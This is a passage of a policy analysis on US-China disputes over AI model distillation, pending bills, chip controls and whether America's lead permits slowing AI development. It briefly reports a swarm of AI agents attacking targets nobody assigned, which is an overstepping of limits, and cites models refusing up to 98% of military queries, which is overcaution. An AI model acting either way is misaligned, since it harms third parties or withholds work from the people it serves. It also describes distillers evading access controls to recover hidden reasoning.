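The BLADE Act also defines an "attack" very broadly. The term covers extracting a closed model's capabilities to train another model if the distiller evades access controls, uses false credentials or simply breaks terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer that the requests were meant for training from their volume and pattern, or from how their timing matched another model's development.

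If a Japanese startup opened one account in its own name, paid full price and trained a small model on Claude's answers, it would violate Anthropic's terms. If the Commerce Department identified it, the law would require the same penalties as for a Chinese lab with 25,000 false accounts. The penalties apply only to foreign persons, so an American company that did the same wouldn't be covered. Neither would American firms that sell conversation logs to Chinese developers, although the House Homeland Security Committee considers them part of the problem.

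Sanctions could hurt American companies too. Cloud providers would have to screen customers for ties to listed labs. Just Security warns that freezing a Chinese developer's assets would raise hard questions for American businesses that have built products on its open-weight models.

A third bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced in October, would have NIST and industry agree on a definition of a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department license remote access to controlled technology. Lawmakers wrote it mainly to cover rented chips, but it could matter for distillation if the department also treated models as controlled items.

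The measures closest to becoming law are about chips. Lawmakers are trying to attach three bills to the defence authorisation bill that Congress passes every year. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve adding them to the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict the renting of advanced chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The Match Act aims to make allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

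The table gives the last recorded step for each bill as of early December 2026. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports the House vote on remote access.

| Bill | What it would do about distillation | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Public list of distillers, optional penalties | House committee approved it, April 22 |
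| BLADE Act | Public list of distillers, mandatory penalties with a waiver | Referred to Senate Banking Committee, August 5 |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary standards | Referred to House science committee, October |
| Remote Access Security Act | Possibly licences for access to models | Passed the House |
| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts | Nothing directly | Cleared for the final defence bill, December 3 |

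Just Security had thought the House distillation bill might also go into the defence bill, but it isn't among the three that Eastland lists. Lawmakers have been working on chip controls for much longer, and a shipment of chips is easier to define and stop than a series of questions sent to a model.

### Beijing's position

The Chinese argument in Chengdu was partly right. Distillation is a standard technique, and Kratsios himself says that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in producing smaller and more efficient models. But this doesn't answer the American complaint, which is also about false accounts, stolen keys and hidden reasoning.

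China's offer to act on theft committed it to very little, because American law doesn't clearly treat distillation as theft either. But American officials could test the offer by presenting the evidence for one of the clearer cases, such as the use of stolen API keys, and asking Beijing to investigate. The Chinese Embassy in Washington has denied the accusations and said that China "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

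Beijing also has its own reasons to keep distillation from being seen as illegitimate. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a package of policies for using AI in manufacturing, which supports distilling models for industrial use. Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged methods that reduce the need for computing power. These policies don't depend on copying American models, because a factory can run a small model distilled from Alibaba's Qwen as easily as one distilled from GPT.

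Many in China see the accusations as an excuse to hold the country back. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai called the April memo part of "a new round of technology controls" and attributed it to American unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models. After the September advisory, China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to "contain" Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware.

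China has ways to carry out that threat. It could reimpose its controls on rare earths, which would hurt American manufacturers. It had also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until late November. And it could restrict foreign access to its best AI models, which Beijing was considering in July as Bessent was threatening sanctions, according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026).

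### The charge of double standards

American developers distill competitors' models too. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had done so and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Some American developers have also trained on output from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the American startup Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

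Unlike the copying Anthropic describes, Thinking Machines' use of Kimi didn't require false accounts, because Moonshot publishes the model's weights. It still shows how hard it would be to keep copied abilities out of American products. If Kimi K2.5 learned from Claude, as Anthropic's accusations suggest, Inkling may have learned from Claude indirectly.

The older complaint is about the American companies' own training data, which is largely other people's writing, mostly used without permission or payment. Many of the authors and publishers are suing. Sokhansanj argues that giving these companies new rights over their models' outputs would let them stop others from learning from those outputs while they continue to train on everyone else's work, and would concentrate power in a few firms.

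That is a good argument against a new property right, but it doesn't excuse the false accounts.

The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) points out that US agencies distill models themselves, partly because models can refuse up to 98% of operationally relevant military queries. The think tank considers this entirely different from covert distillation because the government bought or licensed the models, but it wants Congress to write that distinction into the House bill and the executive branch to explain how its own work complies.

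### What Trump and Xi settled

Presidents Trump and Xi met twice in the autumn of 2026, after their May meeting in Beijing. In late September they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, days after Washington announced its rule on renting chips abroad. Trump said afterwards that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should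 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI in general terms.

None of these announced agreements deals with distillation. China didn't promise to stop it, and the United States didn't promise to withhold sanctions. A safety channel might help if a copied model caused an accident or an attack, but it doesn't commit either country to preventing the copying.

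Both governments have reasons to keep delaying a decision. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that their trade truce has a deadline in January 2027, and that China's commerce ministry had threatened to retaliate against the latest chip restrictions. If the United States sanctioned Alibaba or Moonshot before then, it could lose access to Chinese minerals. If China retaliated first, it would strengthen officials in Washington who already want sanctions.

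## How the size of the lead affects decisions to slow down

If Chinese developers are close behind, American companies can't slow down for long without being overtaken. Estimates of the gap therefore matter for AI safety as well as for trade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress. AI models had begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could, if developers used it well, greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

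But he also argued, in a passage quoted by Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of that time on safety.

If copying shortens the lead, preventing it should leave more time for safety work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei therefore backs measures against unauthorised distillation, along with chip controls and better protection against theft.

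Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his own rule, a lead of that size is too short for a delay of a year or two. To delay that long, the United States would need a longer lead, Chinese labs that slow down too, or an agreement with China.

### Spending the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei proposed a law to limit recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait.

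The table compares the proposed waits with American leads of three, five and eight months, which roughly span recent estimates. The comparison is based on 30-day months and the assumption that each wait delays American progress by its full length while Chinese developers keep their pace.

| Lead | Used by one 60-day wait | Used by one 90-day wait | 60-day waits that use it up | 90-day waits that use it up |
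|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% | 100% | 2 | 1 |
| 5 months | 40% | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| 8 months | 25% | 38% | 4 | 3 |

A lead of five or eight months would probably survive one 90-day wait, but the law would require another wait for each new generation of models. If a new generation arrived every six months, the waits would use up a five-month lead within about a year. The waits could come more often, depending on what counts as "significantly" more capable. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

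The table probably overstates how much of the lead each wait would use, because researchers can keep working with older models. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) modelled a 60-to-90-day wait on every improvement from January 2027. In the model, this delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The longer delay would use 70–100% of a five-month lead and exceed a three-month lead.

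Lifland's model also shows that a schedule delay can be much longer than the resulting delay in capability. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, a delay Amodei called "very substantial". In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up its voluntary 14-day version of the waiting period, that would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

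The leads in the table are also backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. If American progress stopped completely, it would matter more how long Chinese models would take to reach the current American level. When Kimi K3 was about five months behind, scaling01 put that forward-looking lag at 11 months. A 90-day wait is 60% of five months but 27% of 11. But a government that relied on the longer figure would be betting that Chinese progress won't speed up.

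### When the follower slows down too

mtslive's *America First* points out that two common claims are in tension. Chinese progress supposedly depends on copying American models, yet China would supposedly overtake if American models stopped improving so quickly. If Chinese developers do depend on new American models, slowing those models would slow both countries.

A simple formula shows the effect. Let L be the lead in months, D the American delay, and c the share of the follower's progress that depends on copying the leader. The follower then loses cD months, and

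new lead = L − (1 − c)D

With a five-month lead and a three-month delay, the new lead is two months if c is 0, three and a half if c is 0.5, and five if c is 1.

Nobody knows c. The nearest thing to an estimate is the Institute for Progress's finding that distillation cuts a 13-month American lead to about 6.5 months. But that describes the size of the lead at one moment, and c depends on what would happen after a delay. Suppose the United States slows down by three months:

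- If copying always closes half of the gap that would otherwise exist, that gap falls from 13 months to 10 and the actual lead from 6.5 to 5, so c is 0.5.
- If copying is always worth 6.5 months, the lead falls to 3.5 months and c is 0.
- If copying keeps the follower a fixed distance behind whatever the leader releases, the lead stays at 6.5 months and c is 1.

The share probably also differs between skills. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs have gained most in agentic coding, where customers can see a model's commands and edits even if its reasoning is hidden. The share may be falling. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%.

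This complicates the claim that preventing copying gives the United States more time. Better defences lengthen the lead, but they also lower c, so each month of American delay shortens the lead by more. If copying closes half the gap, the United States has a 6.5-month lead and loses half a month of it for every month of delay, so it can slow down by 13 months before the lead is gone. Without copying, it has a 13-month lead and loses a full month for every month of delay, so it can also slow down by 13 months.

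Preventing copying does help if the United States wants to keep some margin. To stay at least three months ahead, it could slow down by seven months if copying continues, or by ten if copying is prevented. Preventing copying therefore allows three more months of slowdown, rather than the 6.5 one might expect from the longer lead.

The effect on the lead also depends on the kind of slowdown. ChinaTalk expects the American lead to survive, or even grow, if labs hold finished models back from release, because Chinese labs would have less to learn from. But holding models back wouldn't slow the development of dangerous capabilities, because research inside the American labs would continue as fast as before. Limits on computing power would slow it, but they would also reduce the lead. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that halving American labs' computing power would set them back by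 a little over three months.

Amodei's waiting period restricts how a developer uses a new model in its own research but doesn't stop the developer from selling access. A Chinese lab could therefore start training on the model's answers while the American developer was still waiting to use the model to develop its next one. Anthropic has avoided this for now by also pausing the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

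### How large a lead is enough

Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". Qian objected in December 2026 that this goal sets no point at which to start slowing down. People in Washington told her that tighter export controls and measures against distillation would make the United States more comfortable with pacing, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how large a lead would be enough.

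Qian thinks the difficulty is more psychological than technical. Even when tests show Chinese models to be months behind, people point to China's other supposed advantages, which she considers mostly exaggerated or irrelevant to frontier models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into computing. Of 100 Chinese researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, although many people expect such researchers to return to China.

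The reaction to new Chinese models supports her point. thezvi counted ten occasions between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 that revived, or could have revived, the idea that China was catching up, and says people often use that idea to argue against any regulation. After K3 came out, Bret Swanson wrote in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, DC at Our A.I. Moment* that China had "nearly caught up" and warned against a bureaucratic "safety" mindset.

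Still, some of the anxiety is reasonable. The uncertainty in K3's score alone meant it could be anywhere from three to seven months behind, so a government that wanted a three-month margin couldn't be sure it had one. The government could make its decision less arbitrary by choosing the margin and the test in advance.

President Trump opposes slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). David Sacks, who now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, objects mainly to regulation. In August he compared mandatory testing before release to queueing for a driving licence, noted that American regulators can take years to approve new aircraft and drugs, and predicted that "China's gonna win if we do this" (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). An approval process that took years would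 use up any plausible lead. A fixed wait of 60 to 90 days is much shorter, but Amodei would let an agency extend it substantially, and he also wants mandatory testing and government power to block releases.

In September Sacks told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that their companies set the frontier, so they didn't need permission, an antitrust exemption or a new regulator. A voluntary delay shrinks the lead over China as much as a compulsory one of the same length, but companies can end it quickly if a Chinese rival gets close. However, Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that waited 90 days alone could easily fall behind another.

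Gary Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, disputes that regulation explains China's progress and suggests working with China instead.

### What rivalry does to caution

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how cautious competing AI developers would be. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

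A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two teams. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly what it can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader is secure as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, so the most safety it can afford is

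s = Δ/e

up to the maximum of 1. As in Amodei's argument, a larger lead pays for more caution. But halving the enmity does as much for the leader's safety as doubling its lead.

In the model, disaster also becomes more likely when teams know more about their rivals. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, the chance of disaster is 25% if no team knows any capabilities, even its own. It is 50% if each team knows only its own, and 52% if they all know everything. Halving the enmity reduces the 52% to 30%. Taken literally, this means that publishing estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models could make the race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also hinder trust, which the two countries would need for an agreement.

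The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which precautions always slow a team down and teams don't learn from each other. Copying violates the last assumption. Sacks would question the assumption about speed, since he argues that customers and product-liability law already reward companies for making their AI models reliable.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested similar ideas on people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move, which advanced them one step in a race, and an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps but carried a growing risk of a setback if they won or tied. The odds that a participant would choose the unsafe move were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks.

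The researchers found these results in exploratory analysis after their preregistered predictions failed, and the effect of being behind was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Participants also risked only their own winnings, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

### Limits that both countries accept

If China adopted the same waiting period and it slowed both countries equally, a five-month lead would stay at five months no matter how many waits followed. Lifland thinks such an agreement matters more than a longer lead. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and no estimate puts the American lead anywhere near that long. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate.

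*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that the US and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice for each whatever the other does. It argues that this view overestimates the rewards of winning and underestimates the risks, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

Amodei also wants to negotiate with China eventually. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he has proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and called at the edge of what is possible. But he rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and asks whether he would support an indefinite pause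 that included every relevant country.

A shared waiting period would be hard to verify because it restricts what a company does with its own model on its own computers. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside American labs, and China would have to accept an equivalent arrangement. Beijing is also suspicious of his motives. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling his plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony.

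Export controls and penalties for distillation could deepen that suspicion even as they lengthen the lead. They could also give China a reason to negotiate if it expected to fall further behind without a deal. If talks failed, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, and a larger lead would again allow a slower pace.
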